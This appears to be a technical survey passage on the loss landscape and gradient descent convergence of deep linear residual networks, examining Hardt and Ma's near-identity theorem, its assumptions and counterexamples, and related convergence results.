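### Two layers with one weight each

The smallest interesting case shows where the bad critical points went. Let the input be a single number with average square 1, and give the network two layers. Apart from the noise constant, the risk is

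f(a, b) = ((1 + a)(1 + b) − r)²

Let D = (1 + a)(1 + b) − r. The slopes are 2(1 + b)D in a and 2(1 + a)D in b. Both slopes are zero if D = 0, and every such point is a global minimum. For r = 2, these points form a curve that passes through a = b = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

If D is not zero, both slopes vanish only at a = b = −1. So for any nonzero r, this is the only bad critical point. The network computes the zero function there, and the loss is r².

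For r = 1, this is the saddle at the origin of the earlier example (1 − w₁w₂)², with w₁ = 1 + a and w₂ = 1 + b. The saddle is strict for every nonzero r because the pure second derivatives are zero and the mixed one is −2r, which gives curvatures of −2r and 2r along the two diagonals.

Both corrections have size 1 at the saddle (|a| = |b| = 1), so the bound τ = 1 includes it and any smaller τ excludes it. The condition τ < 1 in Theorem 2.2 therefore can't be relaxed.

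Inequality (2.3) is also tight in this example. The squared gradient divided by the loss is 4((1 + a)² + (1 + b)²). Over the region this is smallest at a = b = −τ, where it equals 8(1 − τ)², the constant in (2.3) for ℓ = 2. Xu and colleagues use weights x₁ and x₂ with target 1 in the same example and get a factor proportional to x₁² + x₂². This factor is zero at the origin, which is a = b = −1 here, so no positive constant holds over the whole plane. Karimi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for neural network training objectives in general.

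With three scalar layers, the bad critical points are those where at least two of the corrections equal −1. They form three lines, and on each line two corrections are fixed at −1 while the other can take any value. The lines meet where all three corrections are −1. Every second derivative is zero at that point, so the saddle there is not strict. All of these points lie outside the region for any τ below 1.

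### Which assumptions the proof needs

The theorem as stated assumes linear layers of equal width, squared loss, population risk and corrections with norm below 1. The inequality is useful only if Σ has full rank. Most of these conditions can be removed.

The proof uses the small norms only to make the layers invertible. A correction of 5I has norm 5, but the resulting layer, 6I, is still invertible. *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2017) shows that, for plain linear networks with wide enough layers and full-rank data, a critical point is a global minimum if the product of the layers has full rank and a saddle if it does not. Unlike invertibility alone, the norm bound also keeps the layers a fixed distance from being singular, and without that (2.3) has no uniform constant.

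**Full-rank Σ.** If some combination of input features is always zero, then σ_min(Σ) = 0 and (2.3) only bounds the squared gradient norm below by zero. Theorem 2.2 still holds, because the gradient argument still gives DΣ = 0, which makes the excess risk zero. D may be nonzero, but then the network is wrong only on inputs that never occur. The inequality also holds with the smallest *nonzero* singular value of Σ in place of σ_min(Σ), because the rows of DΣ^(1/2) have no component in the null space of Σ. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) similarly gives a convergence rate that depends on the smallest nonzero singular value of the data matrix.

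The theorem is stated for the population risk, but the same proof works for the training loss on a finite set of examples. If Σ is replaced with the average of xxᵀ over the examples and R with the least-squares fit to them, the training loss is also a squared norm plus a constant. The labels no longer need to come from a linear rule plus noise, because R is now the best linear predictor on the training set. However, the global minimum is then a minimum of the training loss, and it may not have low error on new data.

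**Squared loss.** The loss can be any differentiable function g of the end-to-end matrix W, the product of all the layers. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) gives the gradient for one layer as Pᵀ∇g(W)Qᵀ. When P and Q are invertible, this is zero only if ∇g(W) is zero, and if g is convex, W then minimises g. This covers the cross-entropy loss used for classification. *Learning Deep Models* (2018) contains a similar result for critical points whose product has the largest possible rank. It is enough for every critical point of g to be a global minimum, which is a weaker condition than convexity. *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves its result for linear networks under this weaker condition, with no assumptions on the data. If g has a bad critical point, any set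 of layers whose product equals it is a bad critical point of the network's loss.

Laurent and von Brecht also show that differentiability matters over the whole weight space, by constructing a convex loss with a kink for which a two-layer linear network has a spurious local minimum. But the first layer is zero at that minimum. Near the identity, the frozen-layer argument still rules out spurious local minima for a convex loss with kinks, because the loss is convex in each layer separately and any one layer can reach every W.

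The network's width need not be constant. Zou and colleagues study networks of the form B(I + W_L) ⋯ (I + W₁)A, where the fixed matrices A and B map the input to the hidden space and the hidden space to the output. The gradient now contains Aᵀ and Bᵀ as extra factors. If the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input and the output, and A and B have full rank, these factors can't make the gradient zero when the error is nonzero, so there are still no bad critical points near the identity.

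A network with a narrow layer can have bad critical points. Suppose the target is diag(2, 1), Σ = I, and the network maps its two inputs to one hidden number and then to two outputs, with both maps trainable. If it copies the second input and ignores the first, it computes diag(0, 1) and its excess risk is 4. Copying the first input at double strength instead gives diag(2, 0), with an excess risk of 1. The worse solution is still a critical point, because small changes to either map cannot reduce the error to first order. It remains one if we add residual layers between the two maps, each with a correction of zero.

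The theorem assumes that each layer's correction is a single weight matrix, which is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of the linear residual network. If each layer is instead x + VUx, with two weight matrices like the blocks that He and colleagues used but without the ReLU, the theorem fails at the identity, even though the corrections VU are zero there. When every U and V is zero, the gradient for each U contains V as a factor and the gradient for each V contains U, so all the gradients vanish. The network computes the identity, which is wrong unless R = I. In the scalar case with one block, the loss (1 + vu − r)² has a strict saddle at the origin for every r other than 1.

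The proof fails without linear layers. It needs the same P and Q for every input, so that the gradient is a single error matrix multiplied on each side by an invertible matrix. In a ReLU network, each input switches on a different set of units and so has its own P and Q. The gradient is then an average of many products, which can cancel even if none of them is zero. Bartlett and colleagues, in their paper on smooth functions, recover a version of the theorem for nonlinear layers by differentiating with respect to whole layer functions instead of weights. This allows a much larger set of directions than training can use.

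### When the region has no critical points at all

Theorem 2.2 concerns every critical point in the region, but the region may contain none. Suppose Σ has full rank and det(R) is negative. A critical point would need D = 0, so the layers would have to multiply to R. But a product of near-identity layers always has a positive determinant, so the region contains no critical points and the theorem is vacuously true.

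Yun and colleagues present their 2017 corollary as an improvement because it drops the assumption det(R) > 0. Hardt and Ma's proof of Theorem 2.2 never uses the sign of det(R). When Σ has full rank, dropping the assumption adds no critical points to the theorem's scope.

In the scalar example with r = −1, the loss is ((1 + a)(1 + b) + 1)², which is above 1 everywhere in the region, while the global minimum is 0. The gradient never vanishes there, and (2.3) keeps its square above a fixed positive number, so gradient descent with small steps must eventually leave the region.

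The region can also contain no critical points when det(R) is positive but the network is too shallow. For example, two layers with corrections of norm below 1 stretch a vector by a factor of less than 4, so they can't fit diag(4, 1/4). This is why Hardt and Ma also need Theorem 2.1.

If Σ is singular, the region can contain a global minimum even when R has a negative determinant. For example, if R = diag(1, −1), which has determinant −1, and the second input is always zero, the network with every correction at zero matches R on every input that occurs. That network is therefore a global minimum, and it lies at the centre of the region.

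### A claim that is too broad

Hardt and Ma's introduction says that linear residual networks have "no critical points other than the global optimum", which is false without a limit on the size of the corrections. The preceding sentence refers to a theorem about small corrections, but the claim itself does not include that limit. If every A_i is −I, a linear residual network with at least two layers becomes a plain network with zero weights, which is the bad critical point described earlier.

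Later work sometimes states the theorem without its restriction to a region near the identity. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021), for example, attributes to Hardt and Ma a proof that the squared loss of deep residual linear networks has no critical points other than global minima. *Geometry of linearized neural networks* (2016), a blog post written after Ma gave a talk on the result, does limit it to corrections of norm below 1. Zou and colleagues mention a bound proportional to 1/L, where L is the depth. This is stricter than the theorem requires but matches the size of the solutions in Theorem 2.1.

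## Does the residual form change the landscape, or only where training starts?

The theorems so far concern linear layers, where a residual layer with correction A_i has weight matrix I + A_i. A plain linear layer can have the same weight matrix, so for these networks the residual form shifts the coordinates of the loss surface without changing its shape.

### One surface with two sets of coordinates

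Let W_i be the weight matrices of a plain linear network, and set W_i = I + A_i. The plain and residual networks then compute the same function, so they have the same loss. Adding the identity to each A_i only shifts the weights by a constant, so the derivatives of the loss are equal at corresponding points. Critical points and minima therefore correspond, and every saddle keeps its curvature.

Gradient descent also takes the same path. If W = I + A before a step, both networks have the same gradient G, and W − ηG = I + (A − ηG) for any step size η. So the two still match after that step and every later one. This also holds with random batches, as long as both networks are trained on the same ones.

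With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the two-layer loss ((1 + a)(1 + b) − 2)² moves both corrections from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.334. In a plain network that starts with both weights at 1, the weights move to 1.2 and then to 1.334.

Hardt and Ma's theorem therefore also applies to plain linear networks. If every W_i is within τ < 1 of the identity, any critical point is a global minimum. The bad critical point that plain networks always have at zero weights also exists in the residual network, at A_i = −I. When Hardt and Ma contrast the two networks, they are comparing a small region of the residual network's weight space with the whole weight space of the plain one.

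Zhou and Liang (2017), in *Characterization of Gradient Dominance and Regularity Conditions for Neural Networks*, analyse both forms. Near a global minimum, each satisfies a gradient-dominance inequality. With a shortcut around every single layer, the two constants have the same formula, which depends on the smallest singular value across all layers. They explain that the identity helps because I + A_i cannot be nearly singular when A_i is small, whereas a small W_i always is. This explanation compares two regions of the same landscape, one near W_i = I and the other near W_i = 0.

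### The critical points of plain linear networks

Linear residual networks have the same surface as plain linear networks with square layers, so any result about that surface holds for both. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) completely describes the case of one hidden layer. At each critical point, the network computes the least-squares fit restricted to some of its principal directions. The point is a global minimum if the network keeps as many of the strongest directions as the hidden layer's width allows, and a saddle otherwise.

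The earlier network with one hidden unit and the target diag(2, 1) had a critical point with an excess loss of 4, where it fits only the second input, and another with an excess loss of 1, where it fits only the first. Setting all its weights to zero gives a third, with an excess loss of 5. The point with an excess loss of 4 is a saddle. Turning the hidden unit by an angle θ from the second input towards the first and refitting the output weights changes the excess loss to 4 − 3 sin²θ, which falls as θ moves away from zero.

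Baldi and Hornik stated that the main features of this landscape carry over to several hidden layers, but gave no proof. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, supplied one. For any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared loss is global and every other critical point is a saddle. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, found a simpler argument that needs fewer conditions:

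1. Hold all layers but one fixed. The loss is then an ordinary least-squares problem in the remaining layer. If that layer does not have full rank, it can slide to a nearby full-rank solution without changing the loss.
2. Repeat this until the product of all the layers has the highest rank that the widths allow. The network is still at a local minimum with the same loss.
3. At such a point, small changes to the layers can produce any small change to the product within the rank limit. The product is therefore a local minimum of the problem of fitting one matrix with limited rank.
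4. That problem has no spurious local minima.

So depth adds saddles, which can still be troublesome, but no non-global local minima. Kawaguchi showed that the saddles are all strict with one hidden layer, but that deeper networks also have non-strict ones. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2022) identifies which saddles are strict and which are not. A non-strict saddle always fits the strongest directions and leaves out the weaker ones. In the diag(2, 1) example, with at least three layers of width two, non-strict saddles exist at loss values 5 and 1, while saddles at 4 are always strict.

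They also trained five-layer linear networks, starting from points whose distance to a saddle was about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left strict saddles quickly but often spent many epochs on a plateau near non-strict ones. Baldi had already pointed out that saddles with lower loss can be harder to escape because fewer directions reduce the loss.

In residual coordinates, all these saddles are far from the identity. Suppose the layers are square and the target and input covariance have full rank. If only one layer is singular, the products on either side of it are invertible, so the gradient for that layer can vanish only at a perfect fit. A bad critical point therefore needs at least two singular layers, each with a correction of norm at least 1. By Achour and colleagues' criterion, a non-strict saddle needs at least three singular layers.

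### A better place to start

With the usual small random weights, a plain linear network with three or more layers starts near a non-strict saddle, while a residual network starts in the near-identity region. A plain network that starts from identity matrices plus the same small noise gets the same benefit.

The noise has to be small. A large square matrix of independent random entries with variance 1/n, where n is its width, has a spectral norm of about 2. With corrections of that size, even a residual network starts outside the near-identity region. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, Hardt and Ma drew much smaller initial weights than usual and report that this helped training. For a 3×3 convolution with 64 output channels, their formula gives a standard deviation 24 times smaller than the usual one.

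### Weight decay breaks the equivalence

With weight decay, the training objective depends on the weights themselves as well as on the function they compute. The penalty in the plain network is proportional to the sum of ‖W_i‖² and pulls each layer towards zero, while the penalty in the residual network is proportional to the sum of ‖A_i‖², where A_i = W_i − I, and pulls each layer towards the identity. No shift of the weights turns one regularised landscape into the other.

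If ten scalar layers together multiply their input by 4, and each scales it by the same factor, each weight is about 1.149. An L2 penalty on these weights is proportional to 10 × 1.149² ≈ 13.2. In residual form, the penalty applies only to each weight's difference from 1, so it is proportional to 10 × 0.149² ≈ 0.22. Adding layers increases the plain penalty and reduces the residual one. Hardt and Ma suggest that regularisation may therefore offset the extra parameters of a deeper residual network.

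Decay towards zero can also create a local minimum that is not global. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) studies plain linear networks with a single output. With one hidden layer, the all-zero setting is either a saddle or the global minimum, depending on the strength of the decay. With two or more hidden layers, it is a local minimum for any positive amount of decay, because the penalty curves upwards in every direction while the second derivatives of the rest of the loss are all zero there. Kawaguchi's theorem therefore no longer holds.

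Gradient descent can get trapped at zero weights from a wide range of starting values. For example, when the loss is (1 − w₁⋯w₁₀)² + 0.01(w₁² + … + w₁₀²) and all ten weights start at the same positive value, gradient descent with small steps reaches a loss of about 0.1 if that value is above 0.56. Below 0.56, the weights shrink to zero and the loss ends at 1. Without the penalty, the loss would eventually approach zero from any such start.

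Shortcuts do not fully protect a real network from weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues found that ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, also performs no better than a trivial model on CIFAR-10 when the decay is strong enough. Its first and last layers have no shortcuts, so decay still pulls them towards zero.

A milder side effect of decay towards the identity is that it can create local minima. *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (Taghvaei, Kim and Mehta, 2017) analyses a version of Hardt and Ma's network with continuous depth, in which the input changes gradually instead of layer by layer. Without a penalty, every critical point is a global minimum, however large the weights are. Even a tiny penalty changes this. If the target is a rotation by 90°, a network can also reach it by turning 270° the other way. The two turns fit equally well, but the longer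 one has a penalty nine times as large, and the network can't switch to the shorter one without fitting worse on the way. When the penalty is small, the paper's numerical calculations give a local minimum and a saddle for each such longer turn.

These extra minima do little harm. With a penalty strength of 0.001, the loss for the long turn is about 0.02 higher than for the short one, while a network that outputs zero has a loss of 1. Decay can also help keep training in the good region. Bartlett and colleagues name regularisation and early stopping as two ways to keep every layer near the identity.

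### Shortcuts over one layer and over two

In *Demystifying ResNet*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2016) argue that a shortcut over one layer is essentially equivalent to no shortcut, and that useful shortcuts span two layers, as in the blocks that He and colleagues designed. This seems to contradict Hardt and Ma. (Li, Jiao and colleagues are a different group from the one that compared networks with and without shortcuts on CIFAR-10.)

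The argument uses the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, when every weight is zero. Its condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, ignoring signs. Gradient descent needs steps small enough for the direction with the largest curvature, so a large ratio can make progress slow in the flattest direction.

The scalar case shows the pattern. Let the loss be ½(output − 1.5)² for an input of 1.

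- **One layer per shortcut.** The output is the product of the factors 1 + a_i. The second derivative is 1 for each weight with itself and 0.5 for each pair. With ℓ layers, the curvatures are 0.5 (repeated ℓ − 1 times) and 0.5 + 0.5ℓ, so the condition number is ℓ + 1.
- **Two layers per shortcut.** The factors are 1 + v_iu_i. Only the two weights within a block interact, and the curvatures are 0.5 and −0.5 for each block. The condition number is 1 at any depth.
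- **Three layers per shortcut.** All second derivatives are zero, so the starting point is a non-strict saddle.

Li and colleagues prove the same pattern for matrices and for many activation functions. They also show that very deep ReLU networks with two-layer shortcuts can fit the training data with weights close to zero, which is why they study the landscape there.

The calculation is right, but the condition number is a poor guide to training speed here. When each layer has a single weight, a gradient step from zero raises all the weights together. The flat directions raise some weights and lower others, leaving the output unchanged to first order. Gradient descent therefore does not need to move along them. With a step size of 0.4/ℓ, three steps take the output from 1 to 1.47 with 10 layers and to 1.48 with 100, although the condition numbers are 11 and 101. The gradient-dominance inequality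 avoids this problem because it compares the gradient only with the excess loss.

A condition number that doesn't change with depth can still be large. For a linear network with two-layer shortcuts, Li and colleagues' formula reduces to the condition number of (I − R)Σ. If Σ = I and R = diag(4, 1.01), the condition number is 300 at every depth.

The two analyses also disagree about which starting point is better. With one-layer shortcuts, zero weights are not a critical point unless the identity already fits the data. With two-layer shortcuts they are a saddle, so Li and colleagues start from small random weights instead. (Their summary of the main results calls this point a spurious local minimum, but their own theorem makes it a strict saddle except in degenerate cases.)

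Li and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that two-layer shortcuts are special. On CIFAR-10, with the number of parameters held fixed, only networks with two-layer shortcuts kept improving with depth beyond 400 layers. They say that the failure of one-layer shortcuts "clearly contradicts" Hardt and Ma's theory. But the theorem does not predict that one-layer shortcuts will beat a well-initialised plain network. The shift argument shows that in the linear case they can do so only through weight decay. It also explains their finding that linear networks with one-layer shortcuts train much like plain ones that start from orthogonal matrices, since the identity is an orthogonal matrix.

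The shift also applies to one kind of nonlinear layer. If the ReLU σ comes after the addition, as in the 2015 design, a one-layer block without batch normalisation computes σ(x + Wx) = σ((I + W)x). This is an ordinary ReLU layer with weights I + W, which fits He and colleagues' remark that they saw no advantage from such blocks.

### Blocks with a nonlinearity inside

Adding the input to a nonlinear layer, as in x + Vσ(Ux), can change which functions the block can represent. With one input and one ReLU unit, x + vσ(ux) always has slope 1 on one side of zero, while a plain layer σ(wx), or vσ(ux) with an output weight, always has slope 0 on one side.

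Let the inputs be 1 and −1, equally often. If the target is y = x, the residual block fits it perfectly with zero weights, while the plain block vσ(ux) must output 0 for one of the two inputs, so its mean squared error is at least 0.5. If the target is y = 0, the plain block fits perfectly and the residual block has an error of at least 0.5. Shifting coordinates cannot change a surface's lowest value, so the two blocks' loss surfaces are not shifted copies of each other.

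Even without an activation function, x + VUx is not just VUx with its parameters shifted. Both networks have a critical point where U and V are zero, but the residual network computes the identity there, while the other computes zero. In Zhou and Liang's analysis, the gradient-dominance constant for these longer shortcuts also depends on the singular values of the individual matrices inside each block.

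Since x = σ(x) − σ(−x) for the ReLU σ, the residual block x + Vσ(Ux) is a plain block with two extra hidden units per input coordinate, whose weights stay fixed. The residual landscape is therefore a slice through the landscape of a larger plain network. The slice can have critical points that the full landscape lacks, because the gradient has to vanish only with respect to the trainable weights.

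## Does gradient descent reach the global minimum?

Inequality (2.3) guarantees progress only while the layers stay near the identity, and gradient descent changes the layers at every step. A proof of convergence therefore has to track the layers throughout training.

Bartlett and colleagues study this question for linear residual networks in which every layer starts at the identity. They simplify the regression problem by assuming no noise and uncorrelated inputs of variance one, so the loss is ½‖W − R‖², where W is the product of the layers and R is the target.

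### Two kinds of target that descent reaches

Gradient descent converges if the loss at the identity is below a certain constant. The proof tracks both the loss and each layer's distance from the identity. In one step, a layer moves by at most the step size times the current error ‖W − R‖ times a factor that stays bounded while the layers are within about 1/ℓ of the identity. Within that distance, (2.3) also implies that each step reduces the loss by a fixed fraction. The error therefore shrinks geometrically, and each layer's total movement is at most proportional to the initial error divided by ℓ. If the initial error is small enough, the layers stay within the required distance throughout.

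Even with the best choice of its free parameter, the proof applies only if the initial loss is below about 0.0007, so R must be within 0.037 of the identity in Frobenius norm.

The other case is a symmetric positive definite target, which can be far from the identity. Here the layers remain equal to each other throughout training, and they stretch space along the same axes as R. Each eigenvalue then evolves separately. If r is an eigenvalue of R and z is the matching eigenvalue of every layer, one step with step size η gives

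z ← z − η z^(ℓ−1) (z^ℓ − r)

If η is at most 1/(ℓ(1 + ‖R‖²)), where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm, z moves steadily from 1 towards the ℓ-th root of r without overshooting. The corrections are therefore never larger than at the solution, and with enough layers the whole path stays in the near-identity region.

The number of steps is polynomial in the depth and the condition number of R. At the largest allowed step size, the proof gives a count proportional to (1 + ‖R‖²)/λ² times a logarithm, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of R. For diag(4, 1/4), the ratio (1 + ‖R‖²)/λ² is 272 at every depth, whereas the general constant in (2.3) gives trillions of steps.

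### A target that descent never reaches

Let R = diag(−1, −1, 1). Its determinant is 1, so Theorem 2.1 applies, and the half-turn factorisation writes R as a product of layers that are all near the identity.

Descent from the identity follows the same recursion as before. The third eigenvalue has r = 1 and stays at 1. The other two have r = −1, so

z ← z − η z^(ℓ−1) (z^ℓ + 1)

The subtracted term is positive for any positive z, so both eigenvalues fall towards zero, where the term vanishes. With two layers and η = 0.1, z goes 1, 0.8, 0.669, 0.572, and then loses roughly a tenth of its value at each step. The loss falls from 4 towards 1 but never below it. The network approaches diag(0, 0, 1), which sends to zero the two directions it should have reversed.

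Bartlett and colleagues prove more generally that if R is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue −λ and the number of layers is even, the loss never falls below λ²/2. This is because the layers remain symmetric and equal to one another, and an even power of a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

This does not contradict Hardt and Ma, because the norms of the corrections grow towards 1 along the path, and the constant in (2.3) shrinks to zero as they do.

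Pulling the layers back towards the identity doesn't help either. The paper considers a penalty on the squared distance of each layer from the identity, and also a rule that projects every layer back into a ball around the identity after each step. Both leave the layers equal and symmetric, so the same lower bound holds. The result is awkward for the idea that regularisation would keep training in the good region, since here it could do so perfectly and the network would still not fit the target. (With an odd number of layers, a large step could jump past zero, after which z would converge to −1. A projection radius of at most 1 rules this out.)

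Symmetry keeps gradient descent from reaching the global minimum. The layers could make the half-turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and a small rotation either way lowers the loss by the same amount, so the slope in the direction of rotation is zero at the identity. If the layers together turn the plane by an angle φ, the loss is 2(1 + cos φ), which is largest at φ = 0. Gradient descent started at the identity therefore never begins to rotate the plane, and it converges to the saddle.

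Other rotations behave better. If the target turns a plane by an angle θ, every layer remains a rotation combined with a uniform scaling, which a complex number z can represent. With infinitesimally small steps, the product w = z^ℓ then obeys

dw/dt = −ℓ |w|^(2−2/ℓ) (w − e^(iθ))

So w moves in a straight line from 1 to e^(iθ). The line passes through zero only if θ is 180°, and descent converges for any smaller angle. It slows down where w is small, and the smallest |w| on the line is cos(θ/2), which is 0.087 for a turn of 170°.

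If a small disturbance gives the layers a combined starting turn of 1°, then by the same formula the path to the half-turn misses zero by about 0.009, so descent converges after a long delay. Bartlett and colleagues note more generally that training depends continuously on the starting point, so training that starts very near the identity must be very slow on these targets.

### How long the stall lasts

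The stall gets much longer with more layers. In the recursion for r = −1 with ℓ layers, an eigenvalue needs about 2^(ℓ−2)/((ℓ−2)η) steps to fall from 1 to ½. This is 32/η steps for 10 layers, about 14,600/η for 20 and about 6 × 10¹²/η for 50.

Random noise in the initial weights makes the layers differ but may not avoid the delay. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with a single weight per layer, for losses such as (w₁⋯w_ℓ + 1)². He proved that gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the depth when every weight starts close to 1 and the step size is below a constant. The weights shrink together, and once they are all around ¾, their product and therefore the gradient are exponentially small. Eventually one weight crosses zero, the others start to grow, and descent converges.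 Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound on the number of steps.

Xavier initialisation, the usual random start, is no better. At width one, it draws each weight with mean zero and variance one. The typical size of a weight is then below 1 (under 0.8 for a Gaussian), so the product of many of them is tiny from the beginning.

Width one is an extreme case, and gradient descent on a wider network can often go around the flat region. Shamir tested this with 25 × 25 layers, the target −I and depths from 2 to 8. He ran 50 trials for each setting and stopped each one when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. From Xavier starts, the number of steps grew exponentially with depth. From the identity plus noise, it grew exponentially when the noise had variance 1/(25ℓ)² per entry, but not when the variance was 1/(25ℓ). He added that exponential times did not seem common with other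 targets.

The choice of 25 dimensions makes the test harder. Since 25 is odd, −I has determinant −1, and no network with near-identity layers can fit it. To reach −I, the product of the layers has to become singular at some point. But only one of its 25 singular values has to reach zero, whereas a width-one network has to pass through the zero map.

### Balanced starts

*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) replaces closeness to the identity with two conditions on the starting weights.

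The layers must be approximately balanced, which means that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and W_jW_jᵀ are nearly equal for each pair of neighbours. Exactly balanced layers all have the same nonzero singular values, and each of these is the ℓ-th root of a singular value of the product W. The start must also have a deficiency margin c > 0, defined by

‖W − R‖ ≤ σ_min(R) − c

in the Frobenius norm. Every matrix at least this close to R has singular values of at least c.

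The proof is easiest to follow for gradient flow, the limit of infinitesimally small steps. The loss never rises, so W never gets further from R than it was at the start, and the singular values of W stay above c. Gradient flow also preserves balance exactly, so no layer can become nearly singular, and the loss falls at a steady rate. With finite steps, balance holds only approximately. The theorem controls the drift by limiting the step size to a multiple of 1/ℓ³, so its bound on the number of steps grows as ℓ³.

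This theorem also covers identity initialisation, because identity layers are perfectly balanced. With that initialisation, the margin condition holds whenever R is within 0.5 of the identity, compared with 0.037 before.

A positive margin alone implies that every critical point with a lower loss than the start is a global minimum, as a footnote in the paper explains. But the paper also gives an example in which gradient descent diverges from an unbalanced start with a positive margin. This matters for interpreting Hardt and Ma, because it shows that gradient descent can fail to converge even when the loss at the start is low enough to exclude all bad critical points.

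The margin condition is restrictive. When the target is diag(4, 1/4), the identity is 3.09 away from it but σ_min(R) is only 0.25, so the theorem does not apply, even though gradient descent converges. For networks with one output, the paper describes a random initialisation that satisfies both conditions with probability close to ½. It draws the product W at random and splits it evenly among the layers.

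They tested the balanced initialisation on a regression task with 128 features from gas sensors. When they drew each layer's weights independently, an eight-layer network converged quickly only in a narrow range of initial weight sizes. With the balanced initialisation, it converged quickly at almost every size they tried.

### Projecting the product

Bartlett and colleagues propose their own modification of gradient descent for targets that are not symmetric but satisfy uᵀRu > γ for every unit vector u and some γ > 0. Such a target never turns a vector by 90° or more. After each gradient step, their algorithm projects the product W onto the set of matrices with this property, then splits the result evenly among the layers using the balanced factorisation described earlier. The number of steps is polynomial in the dimension, the size of R and 1/γ.

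The drawback is that the algorithm multiplies out the whole network and refactors it at every step. Anyone willing to do that could solve the linear regression directly, and the paper presents the method as a tractable stand-in for regularisers that encourage positivity and balance. The method still excludes diag(−1, −1, 1).

### A zero output layer

Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, change one layer of the starting point. The last layer starts at zero and all the others at the identity, which they call the zero-asymmetric start. With infinitesimally small steps, the loss then falls at least as fast as e^(−2t) for any target and at any depth. The proof is short:

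1. Gradient flow keeps W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ constant for each pair of neighbouring layers.
2. At the start, this difference is zero for every pair of identity layers. It is −I for the last pair, because the last layer is zero.
3. Let Q be the product of all the layers except the last. Substituting these equalities into QQᵀ one after another gives QQᵀ = (I + W_ℓᵀW_ℓ)^(ℓ−1). All its eigenvalues are at least 1.
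4. The gradient for the last layer is (W − R)Qᵀ, so its squared norm is at least ‖W − R‖², which is twice the loss.

Step 4 is the one-layer argument from Theorem 2.2. Hardt and Ma need small corrections to make Q invertible, but here a conserved quantity keeps it invertible however far the layers move. In residual terms, the last layer starts with a correction of −I, which has norm 1, so the starting point lies just outside the near-identity region. It is not a bad critical point, because bad critical points need at least two singular layers and only the last layer is singular here.

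The two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ + 1)² shows the difference. From (1, 1), gradient descent converges to the saddle at the origin. From (1, 0), w₂ immediately turns negative while w₁ grows, and the weights converge to about (1.272, −0.786), whose product is −1.

Ordinary gradient descent needs a step size of order 1/ℓ³, and the loss falls below ε within O(ℓ³ log(1/ε)) steps. The constants are so large that, for the target −I in 100 dimensions and ten layers, the allowed step size is about 4 × 10⁻¹². When Wu and colleagues tuned the step size by hand for each depth in their experiments, the number of steps grew only as the square root of the depth for −I and roughly in proportion to depth for random targets.

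### Fixed input and output maps

Zou and colleagues start their network B(I + W_ℓ)⋯(I + W₁)A, with its fixed maps A and B, from hidden corrections of zero. Descent converges if

σ_min(A)² σ_min(B)² / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

is large enough compared with the square root of the initial excess loss, after allowing for the scale of the data. Large maps give the hidden layers more leverage, so smaller corrections are enough. But they can also make the initial output, and with it the initial loss, larger.

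If A and B only copy coordinates, the two effects cancel and the condition can fail at any scale. In an experiment with ten inputs, ten hidden layers and the target −x plus a little noise, gradient descent got stuck with these maps at widths 40 and 200. The extra width did not help because only the first ten hidden coordinates ever became nonzero.

Their fix is to have A map the d inputs to one set of hidden coordinates and B read the k outputs from a different set, multiplied by a scale α. The network then outputs zero at initialisation for any α, so α can be as large as the condition needs. A width of d + k is enough.

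Take y = −x, with one input and one output. The hidden state starts as (x, 0), and the output is α times the second coordinate. With ten layers and α = 10, each layer adds −0.01 times the first coordinate to the second. The final state is (x, −0.1x), and the output is −x. Every correction has norm 0.01, and no layer reverses the sign of a coordinate. Hardt and Ma also handled the negative sign by adding a dimension, but they had to change the data.

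Besides the extra width, a drawback is that the hidden layers hardly change. The proof keeps every correction within 0.5/ℓ, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes this as "lazy" learning, in which the initial weights are closer to a global minimum than to a saddle. It also notes that a careful choice of initial weights can produce lazy learning at finite width.

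The table applies each guarantee to rotations in a plane and to two of the earlier targets.

| Method | Rotations covered | diag(4, 1/4) | diag(−1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity start, small initial loss (Bartlett and colleagues) | up to 1.5° | no | no |
| Identity start, positive definite target (Bartlett and colleagues) | none | yes | no |
| Identity start, deficiency margin (Arora and colleagues) | up to 41° | no | no |
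| Projection and refactoring (Bartlett and colleagues) | below 90° | yes | no |
| Zero output layer (Wu and colleagues) | all | yes | yes |
| Fixed maps on separate coordinates (Zou and colleagues) | all | yes | yes |

The first three rows are cautious, since descent with small steps from the identity in fact handles any rotation short of 180°.

### Does width remove the problem?

*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) studies wide linear networks with ordinary random initialisation and no residual connections. It requires a width of at least a constant times ℓ·r·k·κ³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the target, where ℓ is the number of layers, r is the rank of the input data, k is the number of outputs and κ is the condition number of the data. With high probability, gradient descent then gets within ε of the global minimum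 in O(κ log(1/ε)) steps, the same as for ordinary linear regression.

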